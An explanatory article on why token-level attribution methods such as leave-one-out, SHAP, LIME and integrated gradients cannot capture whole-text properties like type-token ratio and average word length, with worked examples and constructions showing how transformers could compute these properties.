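# Why token-level attribution misses whole-text features such as type-token ratio and average word length

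## Token scores and whole-text properties

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as favourable or unfavourable for a film review, or human-written or machine-written for an essay. Most current classifiers are large neural networks, and inspecting the millions of numbers inside one reveals little about why it classified a text as it did. Token-level attribution methods are a popular way to explain these decisions. They give each word, or piece of a word, a score for its contribution. These scores suit decisions that depended on particular words. They work less well when the classifier has used a property that no single word has, such as the variety of the vocabulary or the average word length.

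### What a token-level explanation looks like

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, before a neural classifier processes it. Each model has its own tokenizer, so the cuts differ from model to model. BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification, has *wald* ("forest") among its pieces for German, where it ends many place names. The network uses the tokens to compute one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) define an attribution method as one that takes the winning class's score and a text of T tokens and returns T numbers, one for the importance of each token.

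Readers usually see token scores as a heat map, which shows the text with each token shaded according to its score, in one colour if the token raised the score of the class and in another if it lowered it. *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) includes such maps for several BERT classifiers that sort German paragraphs from the European Parliament into originals and translations from Spanish. The paragraphs average about 80 tokens, so a typical map contains about 80 shaded words and word pieces.

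Four methods of computing token scores are relevant here. Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change in the output when a token joins those already added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. SHAP estimates this value. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the output's gradients, meaning its sensitivity to small changes in the input, along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the text with words removed and fits a linear model, with one weight per word, to the outputs.

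SHAP only estimates the token scores because calculating them exactly requires the output for every possible subset of the tokens, and thirty tokens already have about a billion subsets. The results of SHAP and IG look like complete accounts because, as Zafar and colleagues point out, the token scores and the output on the blank input add up to the score of the class. Both methods therefore divide the entire difference between the class score and the blank-input output among the tokens.

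Token scores are plausible for some tasks. In *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) removed tokens one by one from Yelp reviews and observed the output of a classifier trained to identify bad reviews. Among the most influential words were "mediocre", "pathetic", "lackluster" and "flavorless". A bad review is bad largely because of words like these, and each can have its own score.

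### Type-token ratio and average word length

Now take two quantities that belong to the text as a whole. Both start from a distinction between word tokens, the running words of a text, and types, the distinct word forms among them. If a text has N word tokens and V types, its type-token ratio (TTR) is

TTR = V / N

and its average word length is

average word length = (number of letters in all N words) / N.

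The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has six word tokens but five types, since "the" occurs twice, so its type-token ratio is 5/6, or about 0.833. Its words have 17 letters in total, so its average word length is 17/6, or about 2.83.

The average word length of 2.83 and the type-token ratio (TTR) of 0.833 are properties of the whole sentence, not of any single word in it. Average word length is still calculated from a property each word has by itself, since "mat" has three letters in any text. Only a word's effect on the average depends on the other words. A three-letter word raises this sentence's average but would lower the average of most newspaper articles. With TTR, even what a word adds to the count of types, V, depends on the other words. The second "the" adds nothing to V only because "the" has already appeared. If either one were changed to "a", the sentence would have six types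 and a TTR of 1. The repetition is a property of the pair, so attributing it to just one of them would be arbitrary.

What counts as a type depends partly on convention. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, use the sentence "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven word tokens and five types. It has six types if one counts dictionary entries, since the verb "saw" then goes under "see". Whether capitalized and inflected forms count as separate types is also a matter of convention. A neural classifier that splits words into pieces processes more tokens than the text has words, but N in the formulas above always counts words.

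### Why longer texts have lower ratios

TTR falls as a text gets longer. Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, gives the reason: the more words a writer has already used, the likelier it is that the next word is one of them. Zechner measured the ratio at increasing sample sizes in 31 Swedish corpora (collections of text) and it went down as expected. The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. These figures for English come from Sketch Engine's *Type/token ratio (TTR)*, a help page for a corpus-search tool:

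| Text | Word tokens | Types | TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia paragraph | 77 | 53 | 69% |
| A Wikipedia page | 660 | 293 | 44% |
| A Project Gutenberg book | 66,022 | 6,811 | 10% |
| British National Corpus | 96,134,547 | 724,893 | 0.75% |
| Timestamped JSI corpus | 60,409,480,489 | 68,250,885 | 0.11% |

Unlike type-token ratio (TTR), average word length does not tend to fall as a text gets longer. Repeating "the cat sat on the mat" once leaves the average at 2.83 letters but lowers the TTR from 5/6 to 5/12.

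Comparing the raw type-token ratios (TTRs) of two texts mixes differences in vocabulary with differences in length. For the first US presidential debate of 2024, Labbé and colleagues counted 8,064 words of 1,184 types for Donald Trump and 6,729 words of 1,193 types for Joe Biden, which gives TTRs of 0.147 and 0.177. Biden's vocabulary was plainly richer, since he used more types in fewer words, but the ratios overstate the difference. Their model of how Trump's vocabulary grew over the debate predicts 1,062 types at Biden's length, a TTR of 0.158. More than a third of the gap between the raw ratios therefore comes from Trump having talked longer.

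The same confusion can affect a classifier. If one class tends to have shorter texts, raw TTR will help separate the classes even when the writers' vocabularies are equally rich.

Linguists have proposed many corrections for the effect of text length on the type-token ratio (TTR). A widely used one, the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), measures every text in overlapping stretches of equal length, such as words 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages their TTRs. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen tested ten indices on two sets of essays by learners of English and found that raw TTR depended heavily on length and MATTR much less.

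MATTR requires a choice of window size. The *MATTR User Manual* by Covington (2007) suggests 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and a large window for gauging the size of a writer's vocabulary. Bestgen found that the choice can change which of two texts scores as more diverse. A short window also misses distant repetition. If an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction, the overlap lowers plain TTR but does not affect MATTR with a 50-word window. Using MATTR instead of TTR changes little for attribution, because an average of several hundred ratios, like a single ratio, is not a property of any one token.

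### Two meanings of "global"

Labbé and colleagues call TTR a "global stylistic measure". Much of the literature on classifiers likewise uses "global features" to mean quantities defined over a whole text. In research on explanation, "global" has a different established meaning. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over many inputs, while a local explanation describes one decision about one input.

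Global explanations are usually built from token scores, so they miss whole-text properties too. Gholizadeh and Zhou describe computing the scores for each text, then aggregating them over all the texts to get one number for each word in the dictionary. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues did something similar to make their reading of the translation classifiers "less local". They averaged each token's IG score over the test set and listed the tokens with the highest averages. For the translated class, the lists include "spanien", "barcelona", "nicaragua" and "bilbao", which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise Spanish and Latin American subject matter. This finding describes the models' general behaviour, but the lists contain only words, and averaging over thousands of paragraphs could not have added the paragraphs' type-token ratios to them.

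A local explanation, meaning one that covers a single decision on a single input, can concern a whole-text property. An example is "The classifier labelled this paragraph a translation because its vocabulary is repetitive", since no single word in the paragraph is repetitive. The term "whole-text property" avoids confusing the scope of the property with the scope of the explanation.

A property of one document also differs from a property of a corpus. The type-token ratio (TTR) of a corpus can mean either the average of its documents' ratios or the ratio for all the documents combined, which is far lower because TTR falls as text gets longer. A classifier judging a single essay has only that essay as input, so neither figure is available to it.

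The difference in mean TTR between human and AI text can also change direction from one corpus to another. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, computed the mean TTR of human-written and AI-generated documents in three collections built for testing detectors. The AI texts have the higher mean in PAN CLEF (0.590 against 0.555) and the lower mean in COLING (0.608 against 0.626), while both means are 0.494 in Ghostbuster. Length may explain part of the PAN CLEF difference, since shorter texts tend to have higher TTRs and the AI texts there average 575 words against 695 for the human ones. It cannot explain the COLING difference, because the AI texts there are also shorter but have the lower mean. So a statement such as "AI text has a less varied vocabulary" may hold for one corpus and fail for another, and even where it holds, it does not establish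 that a classifier used vocabulary variety to judge any given document.

### From hand-crafted features to raw text

For decades, researchers built classifiers on whole-text properties. Stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, assumes that authors leave measurable habits in their texts. In *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) list vocabulary richness among stylometry's key features, along with word frequencies, parts of speech and punctuation. Stylometry also uses word length. Labbé and colleagues cite counts of "big words" (six letters or more) in the speeches of US presidents, with 37.3% for Millard Fillmore and 25.1% for Bill Clinton.

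Translation researchers have used both type-token ratio and average word length. Translated text differs systematically from text first written in the same language, and linguists call these differences translationese. One long-standing hypothesis is that translators simplify, and simpler text might well have fewer distinct words and shorter ones. Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) included both measures among the features for their classifiers in *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*. Detectors of machine-written text have adopted the approach. Pudasaini and colleagues describe each document by 38 quantities, including type-token ratio but not average word length.

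Type-token ratio (TTR) and average word length are hand-crafted features, which a researcher defines and computes from the text before giving the results to the classifier. For "the cat sat on the mat", the classifier receives a TTR of 0.833, perhaps an average word length of 2.83, and some dozens of other numbers, but not the sentence itself. Attribution methods score a classifier's inputs, so explaining this classifier's decisions in terms of TTR is straightforward. Pudasaini and colleagues applied SHAP to their detectors in this way and obtained a contribution for each linguistic feature, both for single documents and across whole datasets.

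Researchers have since moved largely to networks such as BERT, which take the text itself as input and are often much more accurate. Such a network is not given a type-token ratio, but it may have learned to compute something close to one if vocabulary variety helped to separate the classes in its training data. Suppose it labels a text a translation because of this ratio, V/N. Because the network's inputs are tokens, SHAP, IG, LIME and leave-one-out will each return a score for every token but none for the ratio.

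## How a transformer can compute these properties

BERT and most other current text classifiers are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer can compute type-token ratio and average word length from its tokens, at least roughly, because attention computes averages and both properties can be written as averages over the words of a text.

### Attention as a weighted average

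A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

The attention part consists of one or more heads, which carry information between tokens. For token i, a head computes a weight a(i,j) for every token j in the text. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head also computes a value v(j) from each token, and its output for token i is

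s(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), summed over all tokens j.

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of the values of all tokens in the text. The weights depend on how well the numbers for each pair of tokens match, so a head can spread its weight evenly over the text or concentrate it on tokens of a certain kind. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's numbers separately, and it can approximate arithmetic such as division. After the last layer, BERT computes the class scores from the numbers at a special marker that opens every text.

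A single attention head can compute average word length if every word is one token and its embedding records its number of letters. The head gives each of the N words the weight 1/N and uses the number of letters as the value, so its output is the average. For "the cat sat on the mat", it outputs 17/6.

Real tokenizers complicate this by splitting some words. BERT's tokenizer splits the invented word "wugs" into "wu" and "gs", so an even average over the tokens gives 2 letters per piece, although the word has 4 letters. A second head can correct this by averaging a value that is 1 for pieces that begin a word and 0 for the rest. BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for pieces that continue a word, so the network can distinguish the two. The second average is the number of words per piece, here 1/2. Dividing letters per piece by words per piece gives 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 letters per word. Without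 this correction, the network would underestimate the length of long, rare words, which tokenizers tend to split.

### What embeddings encode about length and spelling

The calculation assumes that a token's embedding records its length, although the network never receives the letters. Researchers test this with probes, small separate models trained to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained probes to predict the number of letters in a token from its embedding and tested them on tokens not used in training. For BERT, the mean squared error was 1.52, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.2 letters. For LLaMA2-7B, a larger and newer model, it was 0.35, or about 0.6 letters. For Word2Vec, an older embedding method, it was 9.48, or about three letters.

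BERT's embeddings therefore encode word length only roughly, but that may be enough to estimate an average over several hundred words, because random errors largely cancel, though systematic errors do not.

Embeddings also carry some information about which letters a token contains. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, the best model they probed. That figure is too high as a general measure because it covers only the letter "z", as Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* They add that longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well from length alone. When they tested all the letters on sets of tokens with matched lengths, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for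 BERT, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was two to four points higher without the matching, which is further evidence that embeddings encode length, since the probes had no other input.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for 16 open models. The researchers placed words of three to nine letters in a neutral sentence and probed the models' internal numbers at each word. The probes predicted the word's length almost exactly as well as a baseline that had only the set of letters in the word. This does not contradict Hiraoka and Okazaki outright, because the set of letters is already a good clue to length and the probes were linear. Hiraoka and Okazaki used small neural networks, which can extract information stored in more complicated forms.

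When the prompt asked for the word's length and included three worked examples, a probe at the end of the prompt beat the baseline by 38 percentage points. So a model can work out a word's length in its layers even when a linear probe cannot find it at the word itself. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found a similar pattern for spelling in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*. They could predict a token's first letter from its embedding with over 80% accuracy in three of four models, but later letters much less accurately. The models still spelled most tokens correctly, and the later letters became predictable in the middle and upper layers.

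### Type-token ratio as an average

Type-token ratio (TTR) does not look like an average over words, since it depends on which words repeat. Let c(i) be the number of times that the type of word i occurs in the text. Then

V/N = (1/N) · Σ 1/c(i), summed over all N words.

A type that occurs c times has c tokens, and each adds 1/c to the sum, so together they add 1. The sum therefore equals V, the number of types. In "the cat sat on the mat", each "the" adds 1/2 and each of the other four words adds 1, so the sum is 5 and the TTR is 5/6.

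A transformer can compute this average in two layers. The following construction is an original illustration of how one could do so, not a finding about any trained classifier. It assumes that each word is one token and that the text opens with a start token, as in BERT.

1. In the first layer, a head at word i attends equally to the start token and to every token of the same type as word i, including word i itself. These are 1 + c(i) tokens, so each gets the weight 1/(1 + c(i)). The value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, so the head outputs u = 1/(1 + c(i)).
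2. The feed-forward part of the first layer computes u/(1 − u), which equals 1/c(i).
3. In the second layer, a head averages these numbers evenly over the N words. Its output is V/N.

For the example sentence, the numbers are:

| Word | c | u | u/(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| cat | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| sat | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| on | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| the | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| mat | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
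| Average | | | 5/6 |

The head must attend to the start token as well as the matching words. If it attended only to the matching words, it would average identical values, and the result would be the same for one copy as for ten. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this property of averages to prove the theorem stated in its title. Including the start token makes the result depend on the number of copies, because there is only one start token however often the words repeat. If the example sentence appears twice in a row, "the" has c = 4 and the other words have c = 2, and the construction correctly outputs 5/12. Average word length doesn't need the start token, because repeating a text leaves the average unchanged.

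### A program that counts tokens

The first step of the construction comes from *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), which introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention heads and feed-forward layers. One RASP program computes a histogram, which gives the number of times each token occurs. For the letters of "hello" it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The program uses equal attention to the matching tokens and a start token, as above, and then recovers the count as c = 1/u − 1. The TTR construction instead computes 1/c from u and adds the averaging head.

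Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on the histogram task. A network with one layer and one head, trained on sequences of up to 100 letters, reached 100% test accuracy. Its attention pattern closely resembled the program's, although they had trained it only on the correct answers. Ordinary training can therefore produce the counting step, at least with an alphabet of 26 symbols.

A function in the RASP paper checks whether a token has appeared earlier in the sequence, which suggests another way to compute TTR. If a network marks every first appearance with 1 and every repeat with 0, the average of the marks is again V/N. The marks for the example sentence are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Both networks output 5/6, but the first divides the type "the" equally between its two occurrences, while the second assigns it entirely to the earlier one.

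In real text, the tokenizer splits some words into pieces, and a network also has to match these as whole words. Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that transformers combine the pieces of a word into one representation in their early and middle layers, so the matching may have to happen after that. A network that matched single pieces would compute a type-token ratio for pieces, which is related but not equal to the ratio for words.

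### How accurately transformers can count

A network can easily keep 26 symbols apart, but language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes counting harder. It compares the vocabulary size m with the embedding dimension d, which is how many numbers each embedding contains. If d is at least m, every token can have its own dimension. One head that attends evenly to all tokens then produces a complete histogram of the text, and the feed-forward part can look up the count of any token. If m is at least 2d, the embeddings overlap, and for any choice of embeddings, this method has an error on some texts of n tokens that grows in proportion to √n. Language models are far into this range. For example, the small GPT-style model that Sato and Sasano trained has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary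 of 50,256 tokens.

Yehudai and colleagues describe a second method, CountAttend, that works with far fewer dimensions. The token to be counted attends only to its own copies, and the head outputs 1/c, where c is the count. But the feed-forward part must then convert 1/c into c, and its width must grow in proportion to the length of the text because the function 1/x is so steep near zero.

TTR avoids this problem because it requires only 1/c, not c. The construction must compute u/(1 − u), but u is never more than 1/2, and over that range the function's slope stays between 1 and 4. A feed-forward layer of fixed size can therefore approximate it equally well for short and long texts. The head's attention still has to become sharper as texts grow, because non-matching words always get a little weight and longer texts have more of them. Also, when many tokens share few dimensions, some have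 very similar embeddings. If the head fails to distinguish two types, it will overestimate c, and the computed TTR will be too low.

Experiments confirm that exact counting is difficult. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count every token in sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. As the vocabulary grew, the error rose until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Extra layers and heads delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones, which suggests that a classifier's internal estimate of TTR could be unreliable for texts much longer than its training texts. When four pretrained language models with two to four billion parameters were asked to give a count immediately, they also became less accurate as sequences grew, though the two with more training on code, mathematics or logic did much better.

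Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, argue that a transformer cannot count as people do, by adding one at each step, because it can update its internal state only as many times as it has layers. This limit does not affect the TTR construction, which processes all the words at once and needs two layers for a text of any length.

These results mostly concern exact counts, but a classifier does not need an exact TTR. If translations have somewhat lower ratios than originals, a noisy estimate will still help to separate them. The theory therefore allows for a classifier that uses vocabulary variety, but gives no reason to expect its internal measure to equal V/N exactly.

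### What trained models encode and what they use

Whether trained models compute these properties has to be tested. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) tested every layer of BERT for 68 sentence properties. In every layer, probes predicted average word length considerably less well than sentence length, so BERT's sentence representations do not preserve average word length particularly well. Training on a task where word length separates the classes could change that.

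Most of the 68 properties were strongly correlated with sentence length, so a probe that seems to detect another property may only be detecting length. Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem when they probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. In their first set of examples, words with high counts tended to be long, and probes beat simple baselines in only 2 of 16 models. After they removed length and two other shortcuts from the examples, probes beat the baselines in 14. TTR falls as texts get longer, so a probe for TTR also has to beat a prediction based on text length alone.

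Translation researchers have also trained a BERT model to predict 108 hand-crafted features from text, including vocabulary variety. Success at this shows that the network can learn to compute a feature when trained to do so, but not that it computes the feature without that training.

Even a careful probe shows only that a property is encoded, meaning that someone can recover it from the network's internal numbers. The network may not use it. A classifier could carry a good estimate of average word length through all its layers and still decide entirely by topic words. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their own results have this limit, and say that showing the network uses a property would require changing the internal numbers and observing the effect on the output.

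Removing parts of a network can be too coarse a test to identify which property a model uses. *Layered Insights* (Alshomary, Varimalla et al., 2025) studied a model that judges whether two sets of texts have the same author by comparing them at every layer. Probes of a version trained on Reddit comments found word structure best represented in layer 4 and sentence structure in layer 3. Removing layers from the comparison one at a time showed that early layers often helped on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the model does use those layers. But each layer encodes many properties, and the experiment cannot determine which of them helped.

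*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, uses a quantity closely related to word length. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Its embeddings encode the length of each token, and heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count. A head's estimate is roughly the number of tokens since the last line break times a typical length of four characters, with a correction for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. After these layers, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the true count.

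They then changed the count inside the model. Deleting the part of the internal numbers that encodes it made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. In another test, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was too long to fit. When they replaced the model's internal count with the pattern typical of other counts, its prediction switched between breaking the line and continuing with the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore uses a sum of token lengths that no single token contains. The corresponding experiment on a text classifier would alter only its internal estimate of TTR or average word length and check whether the label changed.

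## What each attribution method returns when the model uses such a property

Suppose a model outputs only the type-token ratio (TTR) of a text. We then know in advance that the correct explanation of any output is V/N. A token-level method has to express this as one score per token, and its formula determines the scores. The same reasoning applies to a model that outputs average word length. The scores below are original calculations from the published formulas, not measurements on a trained classifier, and they assume that every word is one token.

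### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out gives token i the score

score(i) = f(text) − f(text without token i),

where f is the model's output. In an early application to text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, which meant that the network did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance.

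For TTR, a deletion can have only two results. Deleting one copy of a repeated word lowers N by one and leaves V as it was, so the score is

V/N − V/(N − 1) = −V / (N(N − 1)).

Deleting a word that occurs once lowers both N and V by one, so the score is

V/N − (V − 1)/(N − 1) = (N − V) / (N(N − 1)).

In "the cat sat on the mat", where N = 6 and V = 5, each "the" scores −0.167 and each of the other four words scores +0.033. The signs make sense because repeating "the" lowers the ratio. But once either "the" is removed, every remaining word scores 0, including the other "the".

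The six scores add up to −0.2, although the model's output is 0.833. In general, the total is −R/(N − 1), where R is the number of types that occur more than once, so it is never positive. Leave-one-out scores are not guaranteed to add up to the model's output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a minimal example in which the output is 1 when two inputs are both present and 0 when either is alone. Each input scores 1, so the total is 2.

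The scores shrink as the text grows. In a text of 500 words and 250 types, every word scores about −0.001 or +0.001, depending on whether it occurs elsewhere in the text. A word that occurs 30 times gets the same score as a word that occurs twice.

Attributions this small are easy to overlook beside that of a single influential word. A translation classifier might compute its score for "translated" by adding 0.5 if the text contains "barcelona" and subtracting 10 times the TTR. In a 500-word text with 250 types and one "barcelona", that word would get an attribution of 0.49 and every other word would get 0.01 or −0.01. A heat map would show one bright word on a pale background. Yet lowering the TTR from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the classifier's score by 1, twice the 0.5 that "barcelona" adds.

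For average word length, a word with ℓ letters in a text with average m scores

(ℓ − m) / (N − 1).

For average word length, "on" scores −0.167 in the example sentence and each three-letter word scores +0.033. These happen to be the same two values as for TTR, but on different words. The word-length scores always add up to zero because deviations from an average cancel. In a 500-word text with an average of 4.5 letters per word, a twelve-letter word scores 0.015.

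These figures assume that removing a token means deleting it. Many implementations put a placeholder in its place. Zafar and colleagues, for instance, simulate a dropped token in SHAP by substituting the tokenizer's "unknown" token, which keeps the text at its original length. Leave-one-out scores for TTR then depend on how the model treats the placeholder:

| How the token is removed | Each "the" | Each other word |
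|---|---|---|
| Deleted | −0.167 | +0.033 |
| Replaced, and the placeholder counts as a new type | −0.167 | 0 |
| Replaced, and the placeholder counts as a word but not as a type | 0 | +0.167 |

On ordinary text the model outputs exactly V/N in all three cases. Someone who saw only the scores in the bottom row would have no reason to suspect that repetition affects the output.

### A threshold that makes every score zero

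Now suppose the model outputs 1 if the TTR is above 0.4 and 0 otherwise. A text with 500 words and 250 types has a TTR of 0.5, so the output is 1. Deleting any one word changes the TTR by about 0.001, so the output stays at 1 and every leave-one-out score is exactly zero, even though the output depends entirely on the TTR. At least 84 words must be deleted before the output changes to 0.

Leave-one-out has a known weakness with redundant inputs. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that if two parts of a model's input do the same job and either one is enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents where every agent has an identical clone. The threshold model is an extreme case of this redundancy, because no single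 word in the text is needed to keep the ratio above 0.4.

Classifiers usually output a probability, which changes smoothly, so the attribution scores would be tiny instead of exactly zero. But a confident classifier comes close to the threshold case, because its probability barely changes when the evidence weakens slightly.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value takes combinations of words into account, which leave-one-out does not. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. Token i then scores

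score(i) = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S of the other tokens. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, the factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random order. The score is thus the average gain when token i arrives. The method remains in current use: *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, dividing each output among the tokens of the question and the image.

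The text "a a b" is small enough to work through. It has three words and two types, so its TTR is 2/3. Any single word has a TTR of 1, "a b" also has 1, and "a a" has 1/2. Let the empty text have the value 0 for now. The average gains are:

| Place in the order | Gain from each "a" | Gain from "b" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | −1/4 | 0 |
| Third | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5/36 ≈ 0.139 | 7/18 ≈ 0.389 |

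The −1/4 is itself an average of two equally likely cases. When an "a" is added second, the token already there is either the other "a", so the ratio drops from 1 to 1/2, or "b", so it stays at 1.

The three scores add up to 2/3, as they should. But both copies of "a" score above zero, although deleting either one would raise the ratio to 1. Each copy's score is positive only because of the orders in which that copy is added first and raises the output from 0 to 1. *MinShap* (2026) notes that an input can have a positive Shapley value even when it is redundant given the others, and here the second "a" has one even though it lowers the ratio.

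A quite different model would get the same explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, treat an explanation as a small model of its own:

g = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the token's score and φ₀ is the output on the empty input. Take the additive model that starts at 0 and adds 5/36 for each "a" and 7/18 for "b". Its Shapley values are its own weights, so its explanation for "a a b" is identical to that of the TTR model. The two models disagree on every shorter non-empty text. For "a b", the additive model outputs 19/36, or about 0.53, while the TTR is 1. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes this step in general terms: the Shapley value maps the outputs for all subsets onto a fully separable function, in which each input has its own term.

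Average word length has a formula for texts of any length. If e is the value of the empty text and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, a word with ℓ letters scores

(m − e)/N + (ℓ − m) · (N·H − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The left-hand term is the same for every word. The right-hand term is positive for words longer than average and negative for shorter ones, so longer words always score higher. With e = 0, each three-letter word in the example sentence scores +0.548, and "on" still gets a positive score, +0.092, although it pulls the average down.

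In the sum H, the term 1/k comes from the orders in which the word is added in place k. For a 500-word text, H is about 6.79, and the first 16 terms account for half of it. About half of the contrast between long and short words in these scores therefore comes from the model's outputs on fragments of at most 16 words. This is harmless if the model computes the average exactly, but a trained classifier may respond to 16 scattered words in ways that have little to do with how it classifies an essay. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) raises this concern about methods that remove words. Such methods assume that a classifier behaves predictably on partial text, but a detector might treat missing words as a sign of who wrote the text.

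### The value of the empty text

The empty text has no words and no types, so its TTR is 0/0, which is undefined, and someone has to choose a value. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists two common choices of reference value, the model's average output and its output on a neutral input such as an empty string. Naudot and colleagues use the output on the empty string because a language model accepts it as valid input.

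In "a a b", the choice affects only the gain of whichever word arrives first, which is 1 − e. Each word arrives first in a third of the orders, so every score falls by e/3:

| Value e of the empty text | Each "a" | "b" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.139 | +0.389 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | −0.028 | +0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1 | −0.194 | +0.056 | −0.333 |

The gap between "b" and "a" is 0.25 in every row, so the ranking stays the same, but the sign of the repeated word's score depends on e. The heat map shows the repeated word raising the TTR if e is below 5/12 and lowering it if e is above 5/12. In a text with 500 words and 250 types, the average score is (0.5 − e)/500, which is +0.001 for e = 0 and −0.001 for e = 1. The signs of the scores for average word length also depend on the value given to the empty text. If that value is 4 letters instead of 0, every word in "the cat sat on the mat" scores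 below zero.

Replacing tokens with a placeholder avoids the division by zero, since the text always has N tokens. If the placeholder does not count as a type, v(S) is the number of types in S divided by N. Each type then contributes 1/N, split equally among its c copies, so each word scores 1/(N·c). In the example sentence, each "the" scores 0.083 and each other word 0.167. A transformer can compute TTR by averaging 1/c over the words, so the scores match one real way of calculating the ratio. But they are all positive, so the map shows repeated words as contributing less when they actually lower the output.

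The explanation of the threshold model is also misleading. With e = 0, any single word has a TTR of 1, which is above 0.4, so the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1. Nearly all the fragments that follow stay above the threshold. Each of the 500 words is added first equally often, so each scores almost exactly 0.002. With e = 1, the scores sum to zero, and each is close to zero.

### Integrated gradients

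Integrated gradients (IG) works on the tokens' embeddings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of coordinate i as

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where F is the network's output, x the input and b the blank input, called the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of a token is the sum over its coordinates. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points sufficient for most networks.

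The method's scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. The total therefore depends on the choice of baseline b, just as the Shapley total depends on the choice of empty text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding for text but acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid input. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used the embedding of the padding token, which normally fills out short texts, and Zafar and colleagues suggest the unknown token.

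The baseline also affects each input's share of the total. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input scores 1/2, but with the baseline (1, 0), x₂ scores 1 and x₁ scores 0. Both results are correct because each measures the change from a different baseline.

IG also has a problem along the line between its two ends, because the point halfway between the baseline and the embedding of "cat" is not the embedding of any word. Types can't be counted in a text made of such points, so its TTR is undefined. The network still outputs a number for such a text, and IG uses the gradients at these points. Sarpong and Commey observe that training does not constrain the gradients where the line leaves the region of real data.

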